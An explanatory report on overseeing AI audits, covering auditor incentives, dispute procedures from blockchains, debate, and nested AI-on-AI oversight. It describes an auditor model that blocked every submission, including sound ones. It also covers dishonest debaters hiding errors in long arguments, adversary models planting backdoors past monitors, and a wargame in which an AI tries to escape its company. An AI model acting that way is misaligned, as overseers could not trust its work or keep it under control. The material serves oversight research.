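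Keeping the objections on record would avoid the secrecy of the PCAOB's draft reports. But under this plan, only the company and the auditor take part in the dispute. The company will challenge findings that are too harsh, but neither has a reason to challenge findings that are too lenient. Over many disputes, this would tend to make reports more lenient. One remedy would be to let employees or outside researchers bring a dispute if they have evidence of a missed problem.

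### Who would pay the auditors

Philanthropies and AI companies currently pay for most outside assessments. Company funding is the more obvious problem, but auditors also depend on companies for access to the next model, and could lose that access after a harsh report even if a charity pays.

In other fields, auditors often cap the share of annual fees that comes from any one client at 10% or 15%. That cap is hard to meet with so few frontier AI companies. An auditor that divided its work equally among the six companies that signed the accord, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit, which would weaken the protection.

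They list several alternative sources of payment: insurers, business customers in high-risk sectors, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but recommend only more research, with progress by the end of 2026.

Insurers have a strong interest in knowing the true risk because they pay for the losses, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer that covers at most $500 million loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $500 million one. Some insurers are also moving to exclude AI harms altogether. A levy combined with random assignment, as in Gujarat, is better supported by evidence, although that experiment involved hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors.

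### Paying auditors unless they miss something

Changing who pays won't help much if the payment rewards the wrong thing. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) uses game theory to compare two ways for a government to pay AI auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad. One is a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. The other, which Bova calls "vigilant incentives", pays every auditor but takes the money back from any who failed to catch an unsafe company.

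In the model, 50 auditors serve 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. Good auditing costs 1 unit more than poor auditing and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor auditing never catches one. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have, so each can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when its auditor is good. Unsafe companies develop AI faster but may cause a disaster. Over time, auditors and companies copy whoever is doing best.

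The table shows an auditor's average gain if the government's payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row explains the main result. Companies behave well when the auditor is good, so a good auditor has nobody to catch and never earns the bounty. Raising the bounty makes no difference because a good auditor still never collects it. Auditors stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe. Under vigilant incentives, a good auditor keeps the payment for deterring the company, while a poor one loses it.

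Vigilant incentives don't work perfectly even in the model. Once companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns more than a good one, as the first row shows. Auditors then become complacent, and some companies turn unsafe again. Still, good auditing becomes common in the situations where society would benefit from more caution.

A somewhat similar scheme already exists for food safety. According to Raji and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor certifies a food supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness.

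The weak point is that the government has to find out what the auditor missed. Bova says that governments would need to monitor AI companies independently, but in the model they always discover a miss. If they discover only half, a poor auditor keeps the payment half the time and gains an average of 0.6, more than a good auditor's 0.2. Good auditing pays only if the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery is greater than the extra cost of a good audit. The payment must exceed 2 if the government discovers half the misses, and 20 if it discovers one in twenty.

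Vigilant incentives suit AI failures that happen fairly often and are easy to notice, as outbreaks of food poisoning usually are. A dangerous ability that nobody has yet used may go unnoticed. For rare disasters, the government would have to test some models itself or add a large fine for missing something.

### Competing private verifiers

One alternative to the oversight body would give private firms more power. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI companies must buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The government would set the results it wants, and regulators would keep their licenses only if their clients achieved them. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government wouldn't have to rewrite its rules whenever the technology changed.

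The drawback is that companies would choose their verifier. Raji and colleagues cite studies showing that car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to pick lenient ones. The threat of losing a license is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the government can measure the results.

A regulator can't measure in time how well verifiers prevent rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a careless verifier have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a careful one have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless verifier still has a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the careful one. A regulator that looked only at results would probably renew both licenses. It would also have to inspect the verifiers' methods, as the proposed oversight body would. Competing verifiers make more sense for common harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, where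 a regulator can learn a good deal from a year of data.

### Government institutes as auditors

Governments could also do the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the possible harm was great and uncertain, the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies help to design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

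Frontier AI looks more like aviation by most of these measures. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Private firms could run black-box tests and audit governance and security, under public oversight. Such a public body might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU.

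The comparison shows how governments have divided the work, but not whether they divided it well. Brundage and colleagues, for example, cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to show what happens when regulators defer too much to a company's own certification.

Brundage and colleagues prefer mainly private auditors because governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology, and because giving one institution all the power over AI oversight would be risky. Private auditors also do better than a government regulator in Bova's model. A government regulator with the same ability to detect unsafe behavior deters more of it, but also slows companies down when the risk is low, whereas private auditors stop investing if they aren't needed. However, Bova finds that this overregulation matters much less when a disaster would mainly hurt people outside the company. People most want frontier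 AI audits for that situation, so the model gives little reason to keep governments out of them.

Stein and colleagues suggest that government institutes review audits by others. An institute that already tests models would be well placed to repeat parts of private audits, and the oversight body could act on the institute's findings.

### Researchers and civil society

*Addressing the regulatory gap* argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital, and Raji and colleagues would extend certification to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists. These auditors have no client to please. One journalist in the 2022 survey project described giving the audited company all the data and code, hoping it would find any mistakes before publication, a check that few paid auditors invite.

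Companies have sometimes responded to outside scrutiny with legal threats. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith and disclose problems responsibly.

With that protection, outsiders could find harms that affect the public and might embarrass an auditor who had missed them. But they couldn't discover a secret training run or judge how well a company protects its models from theft, so they can't replace auditors with confidential access.

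### Too few experts

The most practical objection to an oversight body is that few people are available to staff it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff.

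An oversight body would hire from the same pool of evaluators as the auditors it oversees. If there are 300 such people and it hires 30, a tenth of them will have moved from evaluating AI to overseeing other evaluators. Many experts also own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members do so if they disclose it. They also want to train academics to work on audits part-time.

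The shortage of experts is a good reason to start small. A body with a dozen inspectors could re-perform selected tests at a handful of companies, and it would need to grow only if the number of audits did. The shortage is a weaker reason to have no oversight, since it makes it more likely that some of the people selling audits aren't very good.

### Standards that age in months

Standards often take years to write, but AI can change substantially in months, so an auditor who carefully follows an old standard may test for outdated risks. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping an audit's goals stable while letting its methods change, and they want its conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change.

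The proposal requires final government approval, which could make the body as slow as the government if officials have to approve every change in method. It would be faster for the government to approve only the goals and let the body change the methods, but the body could then more easily weaken a test without anyone noticing. Publishing each change with the reasons for it would reduce this risk, although some details would have to stay secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass the tests.

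### Capture and the top of the chain

Many organizations with different interests, including audit firms and companies that build or test AI, would like to influence the new body. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. Established audit firms would benefit from standards that reward paperwork, because they already know how to sell it. A board with many outside members would help, but outsiders often depend on the industry's experts to explain what a rule would do.

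Giving several governments a say in appointments would protect the body from any one of them. But if the body could punish American auditors, a board member chosen by another country would be hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's PCAOB ruling. Separate national bodies with shared standards would be easier to set up, but they would have to trust one another, as Europe's accreditors do.

Under the 2026 plan, governments would approve the oversight body's standards and could remove its board. These powers are useful against a board that is openly corrupt or incompetent, but they don't reveal whether a particular inspection was any good. A government can also use them to replace a board it finds too strict, as the recent history of the PCAOB shows.

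The plan would be stronger if someone outside the body regularly repeated a few of its inspections and published the results. A government institute from another country could do this, since it would already have people who can test models and the body wouldn't appoint or pay it. Legislators and journalists could then compare the body's verdicts with independent measurements.

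## Dispute procedures that narrow to one checkable step

Repeating an inspection usually takes about as much work as doing it the first time. When two people disagree about the result of a computer program, a referee can do far less work to find out who is wrong, by narrowing the disagreement to one tiny step and checking only that. Some blockchains already settle disputes this way. AI researchers have tried to extend the idea to arguments between models, but the results are less certain because an argument doesn't always break into steps that somebody can check.

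### Halving the disagreement

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes refereed delegation, a method for a customer who pays others to run a program too large for the customer's own computer. The customer gives the same job to several servers, accepts the answer if they all agree, and acts as referee if they don't.

Suppose the program takes a million steps, and servers A and B report different results. Each can reconstruct the full state of the machine, including its memory, after any step. They agree on the starting state but not on the final one. The referee asks both for the state after step 500,000. If they agree there, the referee looks at the second half of the steps. Otherwise, it looks at the first half. The referee then asks for the state at the middle of that half, and so on.

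| Rounds completed | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 31,250 |
| 10 | about 977 |
| 15 | about 31 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, A and B agree on the state before one step and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that step and finds at least one server wrong. A program of a billion steps would need only ten more rounds.

Sending the full state each time would be slow, so the servers send a hash, a short value that changes if any of the data changes. At the end, the losing side can't change its claim about the state, because the few pieces of memory it reveals must match the hash it has already sent. This relies on nobody being able to find two states with the same hash, a standard assumption in cryptography.

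According to the fuller account in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the customer gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The paper also describes a working prototype for Windows programs. A majority vote among ten servers would fail if nine of them colluded, but here the honest tenth server could still win the dispute. If all ten give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the referee checks nothing.

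### What the referee still has to get right

The referee is still a final authority, but it only has to carry out one step correctly, enforce the rules, and rule against a server that stops replying. Anyone who has the record of the dispute can repeat the step, so a corrupt or careless referee would be easy to expose. The usual doubts about whether a checker is competent, independent and undeceived matter little when the check is a single addition.

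They do still apply to whoever decided what the program should compute. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes a similar point about simple, hand-written programs that check AI agents. Such a program doesn't have the faults the agent has as a model, but it may read the same faulty data, and its author may share a misunderstanding with the person who set up the agent. It also misses problems it wasn't written to check for. In New York, a referee could have caught auditors who calculated an impact ratio above 1, but it would have approved a correct calculation that left out every applicant of unknown race, because the city's rule allows that.

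### Applying it to AI models

Training an AI model is also a computation, so in principle a referee can settle a dispute about it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for customers who pay others to train or run models. The referee finds the first training step where two trainers' results differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

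To keep storage down, trainers save the training state only occasionally and rerun short stretches if a dispute arises. With 20 saved points at each level of the search, they rerun 1/20 of the training, then 1/400, and so on, which adds up to less than 6% of the training.

The harder problem was that two honest trainers can get different results. Computers round decimals, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes chips add in the same order, which slowed training and running a small Llama model by around 60%. The customer also pays for the job at least twice. The total is still less than ten times the cost of running the program once, whereas a cryptographic proof that the work is correct costs at least 10,000 times as much.

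An auditor could use a system like this to test whether a company trained a model on the data it declared. But somebody would first have to repeat the whole training run, which is unrealistic for the largest models. Even then, the result would not show whether the model is safe.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) addresses a question closer to those auditors ask. A researcher must choose the more accurate of two models, which might, for example, predict how proteins interact. Finding each true answer requires an expensive experiment, and detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy by testing the models on a sample could take on the order of 10,000 experiments.

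Instead, the researcher sends the sample to two rival experts, who report the true answers and the models' predictions. If the experts disagree about any values, the researcher checks one of them by experiment and from then on believes the expert who was right. One experiment is enough because the method assumes that at least one expert is honest, so an expert caught in an error must be the dishonest one. In practice, an honest expert can make a mistake, and the researcher would then trust the liar. The experts may also need an astronomical amount of computing when the two models are almost equally accurate and the researcher still wants the better one.

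### Deposits and deadlines

Blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, regularly use dispute procedures of this kind. Every computer on the network repeats every calculation, which makes calculations expensive. An "optimistic rollup" therefore does the work elsewhere and posts only the result, with a deposit. The ledger accepts the result unless somebody challenges it in time. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) explains that the winner of a challenge gets their deposit back and the loser forfeits theirs.

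Most large rollups allow about seven days for a challenge. A computer can detect a wrong result much faster, but each move in the dispute is an entry on the ledger, and a cheat might pay to keep an honest challenger's moves off it. A longer period makes this blocking harder to sustain, but it also makes honest users wait longer for their results to become final.

Arbitrum, one of the main rollups, used to let only approved participants challenge results. The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation* explains that if anyone could do so, a cheat willing to keep losing deposits could open disputes indefinitely. The new system, BoLD, lets anyone take part and limits how long disputes can last. According to Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction*, participants have about 6.4 days to raise disputes and the same again to resolve them, about 13 days in total.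 A Security Council then has two more days to intervene.

The designers kept that council as an ultimate human authority in case the procedure itself goes wrong. Arbitrum guarantees that the correct result will win only if at least one honest party takes part and doesn't run out of resources. It is hard to determine in software which of the smaller deposits placed during a dispute came from the honest side, so refunding the honest side's deposits takes extra work. Arbitrum warns other networks against copying the open system with different settings, because the wrong deposits and deadlines invite spam and attacks.

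### Nobody looks if nobody cheats

Most results go unchallenged, but somebody still has to check them. If cheating is rare, a person who checks results all year may find nothing and earn nothing. Checkers then give up, and cheating becomes safe. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. Bova's model of AI auditors had the same problem, because good auditors deterred the behavior they were paid to catch.

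Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, proposed a remedy as part of TrueBit, a system that pays people for finding errors and makes sure that some exist. About once in every thousand tasks, TrueBit requires the solver to submit a wrong answer, and whoever catches it wins a jackpot.

This is the same idea as the planted faults in Rahman's contract. It requires a jackpot of at least 1,000 times the cost of checking a task, and a jackpot that large can attract fraud. If the jackpot were 1,000 units and the deposit only 10, a solver could submit a wrong answer, report it under another name and make 990. The deposit therefore has to be larger than the expected jackpot.

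Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that verification would add 500% to 5,000% to the price of a task, or $50 to $500 on a $10 task. They accept this because they think it unrealistic to assume that one honest person will always check for free. They are probably right about anonymous public networks. AI audits might attract more unpaid checkers, since academics and journalists have exposed faulty systems without expecting a reward, but nobody can rely on them to check every audit.

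### Who gets the reward

Paying challengers can fail to deter cheating even when someone is checking. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, point out that a cheat who is caught can have a friend make the challenge. In many systems, only one challenger wins the reward, which comes out of the cheat's deposit. If the friend wins it, the cheat gets most of the money back.

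Suppose a cheat has deposited $100,000, and a successful challenger receives 80% of it. Of the 50 possible challengers, 20 are working with the cheat. Each challenger spends $200 to find the error and $1,000 more to prove it.

| | One winner, and the cheat controls the order of challenges | All 50 challengers share the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The cheat's side gets back | $80,000 | $32,000 |
| The cheat's side loses | $20,000 | $68,000 |
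| An honest challenger gains | −$200 | $400 |

In the first case, honest people stop looking for errors. Selling first place in an independent auction doesn't help, because challengers bid until the winner's profit is gone, and none of them recovers the cost of finding the error. A random draw among challengers can work if the reward is large enough to cover what they all spent looking. Sharing the reward works regardless of the order in which they challenge, but the deposit must then grow with the number of challengers.

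The model assumes that fewer than half the challengers are corrupt and that an honest challenge always succeeds. The warning also applies outside blockchains. If a regulator paid a bounty to the first person to expose a bad AI audit, the auditor could have a former colleague claim it.

### Debate between AI models

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using disputes to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models, both trained to win, give different answers to a question and take turns criticizing each other, and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that honest answers would win even when the judge couldn't have found them alone.

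The argument for this comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can solve only fairly easy problems alone. With one adviser, who may be dishonest, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. With two opposing debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger.

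Suppose two debaters disagree about whether White can force a win in a board game within 40 moves, with 30 options at each move. There are about 10^59 possible games, too many for any judge to look through. But if the debater who answers yes plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to watch one game. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the answer is yes.

Perfect play is a very strong assumption, because it could require unlimited computing power. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described a version of debate in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against a dishonest opponent with far more. Their proof requires that the task can be written as a step-by-step computation, though some steps can be human judgments. This makes debate similar to refereed delegation, where the honest side can always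 find the error because it has done the calculation itself.

### Arguments too long to refute

Often the honest debater has no such calculation to compare. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is false but can't point to the faulty step.

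For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number isn't prime without finding a factor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, and divides the claim into 100 parts: no number in the first range divides it, no number in the second range does, and so on. At least one part is false, but finding out which could take longer than the age of the universe. If only one is false and the honest debater challenges a part at random, they have a 99% chance of picking a true one and losing. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them.

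Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true but doesn't have to say which are false. The prover can then contest an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims. In the example, the estimator could call each of the 100 parts 99% likely. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

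They proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as its opponent. The main condition is that the honest argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. The argument about the 100 ranges isn't stable, because lowering each part from certain to 99% likely ruins it. The judge must also be right about the smallest claims. The proof solves the problem only for true answers that have a stable argument, and nobody knows how many answers to important questions do.

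### Debate experiments

Experiments have tested debate mostly on reading comprehension. The debaters can read a story that the judge can't, which simulates a situation where the models know more than their judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%.

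Julian Michael and colleagues had used human debaters a year earlier, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In both experiments, software confirmed that the debaters' quotations came from the story. Part of each dispute therefore ended in a mechanical check, which a judge in a real case may not have.

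*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, covered more subjects, including mathematics and coding. Debate again worked better than a single adviser. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. The second situation is closer to debate's intended use, in which the judge has all the evidence but still can't understand it. The models in these experiments were far weaker than today's, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a judge would resist a current model trained to win.

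### CrossAudit's rulebook

*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) builds disputes into the supervision of AI agents that do scientific research. An agent from one company does the work, and a model from another company audits each piece against a human-written rulebook. Ordinary scripts run first, and no model can overrule them. The auditing model can block work only by citing a rule, and its opinions about style or method are only recorded.

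The person in charge can dispute a finding by naming the rule and giving reasons. The same auditor then reconsiders the finding once and either withdraws or upholds it. The agent that did the work may not dispute findings, because it might persuade the auditor to change its mind. After a default of three rounds, any remaining disagreement goes to the person. The chain therefore always ends, but the dispute adds little independence, since the auditor reviews its own decision.

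Dong and Chen tested auditors on 30 invented pieces of research, 20 of which contained a total of 43 planted defects.

| Auditor | Defects found, of 43 | Sound pieces blocked, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 17 | 0 |
| Claude models | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 (37 under stricter scoring) | 10 |

GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 pieces, so its verdicts didn't separate the sound pieces from the rest. One reason was a rule that every number must have a unit and a source. Some numbers in the sound pieces had no source, and GPT-5.1 applied the rule literally, while the Claude models applied it as its author intended. Dong and Chen had to rewrite the rule, because disputing the findings one by one wouldn't have fixed the problem.

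The trial is weak evidence about the models because each ran only once, under conditions that differed between models, and an audit of the project found that the answer key had been public. Dong and Chen accepted and published that finding. Dong also uses a similar system in his chemistry research. By August 2026 it had raised 23 distinct problems, and he had fixed 20 of them. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how many he would have found without it.

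Reducing a dispute to a calculation, where possible, helps because a script can then check it. In one small example, an auditing model had to decide whether two energy values matched after a change of units. It used the correct conversion factor but got the multiplication wrong, and its errors were up to 20 times as large as the difference it was judging. A four-line script did the same conversion correctly every time.

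### Ruan's unfinished proof

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes oversight on a much larger scale, for whole economies of AI agents. The framework separates the agents that write rules from those that do the work and those that judge it. More than 60 AI institutions would supervise the other agents and one another. A board of people from the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, would sit at the top of the system, which the foundation is developing.

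Ruan acknowledges weaknesses in the board. Its members may not understand the disputes that reach them, and would then in effect defer to the AI institutions they oversee. They may have too many decisions to make, and they have a financial interest in some of the outcomes. Ruan suggests adding outside members and requiring people with a conflict of interest to stand aside, but the current design includes neither. The framework also relies on regulators and civil society.

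Ruan lists "recursive audit termination", or whether the chain of auditors ends in a well-defined authority, among the open problems. The design has such an authority, but Ruan has no formal proof that every chain leads to it and proposes to look for one.

Such a proof might not settle much. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) models overseers as able to tell only some situations apart. If the number of situations is finite, any chain of overseers, each sharper than the one before, must end, but no overseer in the chain can certify the last one. An AI system can sometimes show that its supervisor notices less than it does, but it can't verify that a sharper supervisor's answers are right. Ruan's proof would establish that the chain ends, but people would still need a reason to trust the last overseer.

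### Judgments, secrets and missing challengers

Refereed delegation can supply that reason because its last step is trivial, but many disputes about AI have no such step. If two auditors disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, a referee can narrow the disagreement to particular tests and check whether the results are accurate. The auditors may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Both can be honest, so a procedure that assumes one of them must be wrong would punish an honest auditor. Arun and colleagues had to rewrite basic arithmetic software so that computers correctly running the same computation would agree to the last digit, and nobody can make auditors' judgments about risk agree in that way.

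*AgentCity* (2026), another design that separates powers among AI agents, leaves such cases to adjudicators linked to identifiable people. The adjudicators can authorize reviews of subjective work, and a public record shows their decisions. Outsiders can use the record to spot an adjudicator who always favors the same company, but not to confirm that any single decision was right. The best available check on a judgment is probably a second opinion from someone with different interests, and a vote or a court has to make the final decision.

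Secrecy is another problem, because a challenger needs to see nearly all the evidence to know that there is something to dispute. It does little harm once a dispute begins, since the parties then reveal only the step in question. Blockchain challengers can recalculate any result from public data, but the evidence behind an AI audit may include unreleased models and security plans. CrossAudit sends unpublished research to a second AI company, which many laboratories wouldn't allow. A regulator could instead give a few vetted challengers full access, though they would need some oversight themselves. It could also require the company to lodge a fingerprint of the evidence when the audit ends, so that any later changes to the files could be detected.

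Finally, somebody must have the right to object. On Arbitrum, anyone with a deposit can force a ruling. Under Article 37 of the AI Act, an outsider can complain about a certifier but can't compel the Commission to investigate. Copying Arbitrum's rule would help only partly, because people harmed by an AI system may be unable to afford a deposit. A week to object would also be far too short, since a serious audit takes months and its mistakes may take years to appear. A public fund could pay the deposit for people with plausible evidence, but an official would have to decide whose evidence is plausible.

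## AI systems that oversee AI systems: experiments and proofs

A referee can settle a dispute over a computation with little work only if a rival has done the same computation and has an incentive to win. AI agents at work usually have no such rival, so companies often have another AI model monitor them. Researchers have measured how well weaker models supervise stronger ones and how often models make the same mistakes. Others have tried to establish by proof whether a chain of AI overseers can end in something people can rely on.

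### Why use AI to check AI

People can't read everything AI agents do. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the volume of activity tires human overseers and makes them too ready to trust the machine, and the reasoning behind a decision they review may be spread over many handoffs between agents.

Asking people to review more can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because reviewers get tired, the safest policy sends them fewer cases than the maximum. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them dangerous. A reviewer who must approve all 1,000 might catch only 30% of the dangerous ones, or six. If software picked out the 100 most suspicious actions, including 15 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer caught 90% of those 15, the reviewer would catch 13 or 14. But the software would then be an overseer too, and somebody would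 have to check it.

AI is also good at some of this work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. AI-based systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities and 18 previously unknown ones in real open-source programs, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI overseer can have the same faults as the AI it watches, and adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not itself prevent them.

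The most ambitious plan is nested oversight, in which a trusted AI system checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger system passes, people treat it as trusted and use it to check one that is stronger still. Trust starts with the weakest overseer and has to extend up to systems that nobody could have checked directly, whereas authority in the US system for financial audits comes down from Congress and the courts.

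### Four games between overseer and adversary

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests single steps of this process by having AI models play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary trying to defeat it.

They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives each player's expected chance of winning. A player has a 50% chance against an equal, 24% against someone 200 points higher, and 9% against someone 400 points higher. In each game, every model got one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

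They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a player plays very badly, like a toddler at chess. Skill then rises with ability until the player has mastered the game, after which more ability doesn't help, as in tic-tac-toe. A simple counting game showed this pattern. The four oversight games gave the following results.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
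|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden killer | Both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Say whether someone has tampered with a program | Both sides, adversaries more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | The overseer | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance that a trusted overseer, using the best number of nested steps, successfully oversees an adversary rated 400 points higher in general ability. Even the figure for debate is poor, because a judge tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

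The success rates are extrapolations. The 14 models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a spread of 274 points. The researchers fitted lines to the results and extended them to a gap of 400 points. They also told the models to act as adversaries, which may not resemble how a model with aims of its own would behave. The rates are better evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap grows than of how often it would fail in practice.

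In Backdoor Code, more capable adversaries did better mainly because they more often produced an altered program that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working altered program from a stronger model than one from a weaker model. This finding is more encouraging than the task's success rate, but the task used small programs, and the tampering was often obvious to people.

### How many steps to take

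To find the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues divide the gap in general ability into equal parts and use the Elo formula to calculate the overseer's chance of success at each step. They multiply these chances together, because the whole chain fails if any step fails. They repeat this for every number of steps from one to 20 and choose the number with the highest result.

The calculation is simplest if a model's skill at the game rises by one point for each point of general ability, for overseers and adversaries alike. Let D be the total gap in general ability, and let A be the overseer's advantage over an equally capable adversary, both in rating points. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

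[1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

For example, suppose the gap is 1,200 points and the overseer's advantage is 600, so the overseer beats an equally capable adversary 97% of the time.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 600 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 7 | 171 | 92% | 57% |
| 10 | 120 | 94% | 54% |
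| 20 | 60 | 96% | 42% |

Smaller steps are easier, so going from one step to seven helps a lot. But no step, however small, can succeed more than 97% of the time, so beyond seven steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of making each step easier.

When the overseer has a very large advantage, the chance of failure at each step is tiny, and the total chance of failure is roughly n × 10^((D/n − A)/400). This is smallest when n is D × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap. A gap of 1,200 points gives 6.9 steps, which agrees with the table. If the overseer has no advantage over an equal, Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best, since splitting the gap only adds contests that the overseer will probably lose.

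Every step in a nested chain has to work, whereas redundant layers of auditors can catch a fault as long as one layer is alert. Errors that tend to occur together hurt redundant layers, but they can make a nested chain slightly more likely to succeed than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts. The researchers acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that reduce or worsen errors.

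A more serious weakness is that winning a game doesn't make the stronger model trustworthy. If an overseer catches an adversary, someone still has to fix that model before it can oversee anything else. The calculation also covers only one climb up the chain. If developers had to repeat the climb for each new generation of AI, with a 10% chance of failure each time, their chance of avoiding any failure would drop below half after seven generations.

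*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Kale and colleagues (2025) found ways of organizing monitoring that let weaker models oversee stronger agents. They also found that sending people only selected cases, rather than every case, improved detection by about 15% when monitors raised false alarms in 1% of harmless cases. This fits the argument about tired reviewers and suggests that the success of oversight doesn't depend only on the ability gap.

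### Models that make the same mistakes

Even a very capable AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined shared errors among 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 on a résumé task. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer.

Some of this agreement is easy to explain. Two models from Meta's Llama family, one built from a language model related to the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions and agreed on more than 99.8% of those, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models. A buyer who chose one to check the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

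More accurate models also had more similar errors. Ghanem cites a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that agreement on mistakes, after allowing for chance, rose as models became more capable. So the best available overseer may also be the most likely to share a frontier model's blind spots.

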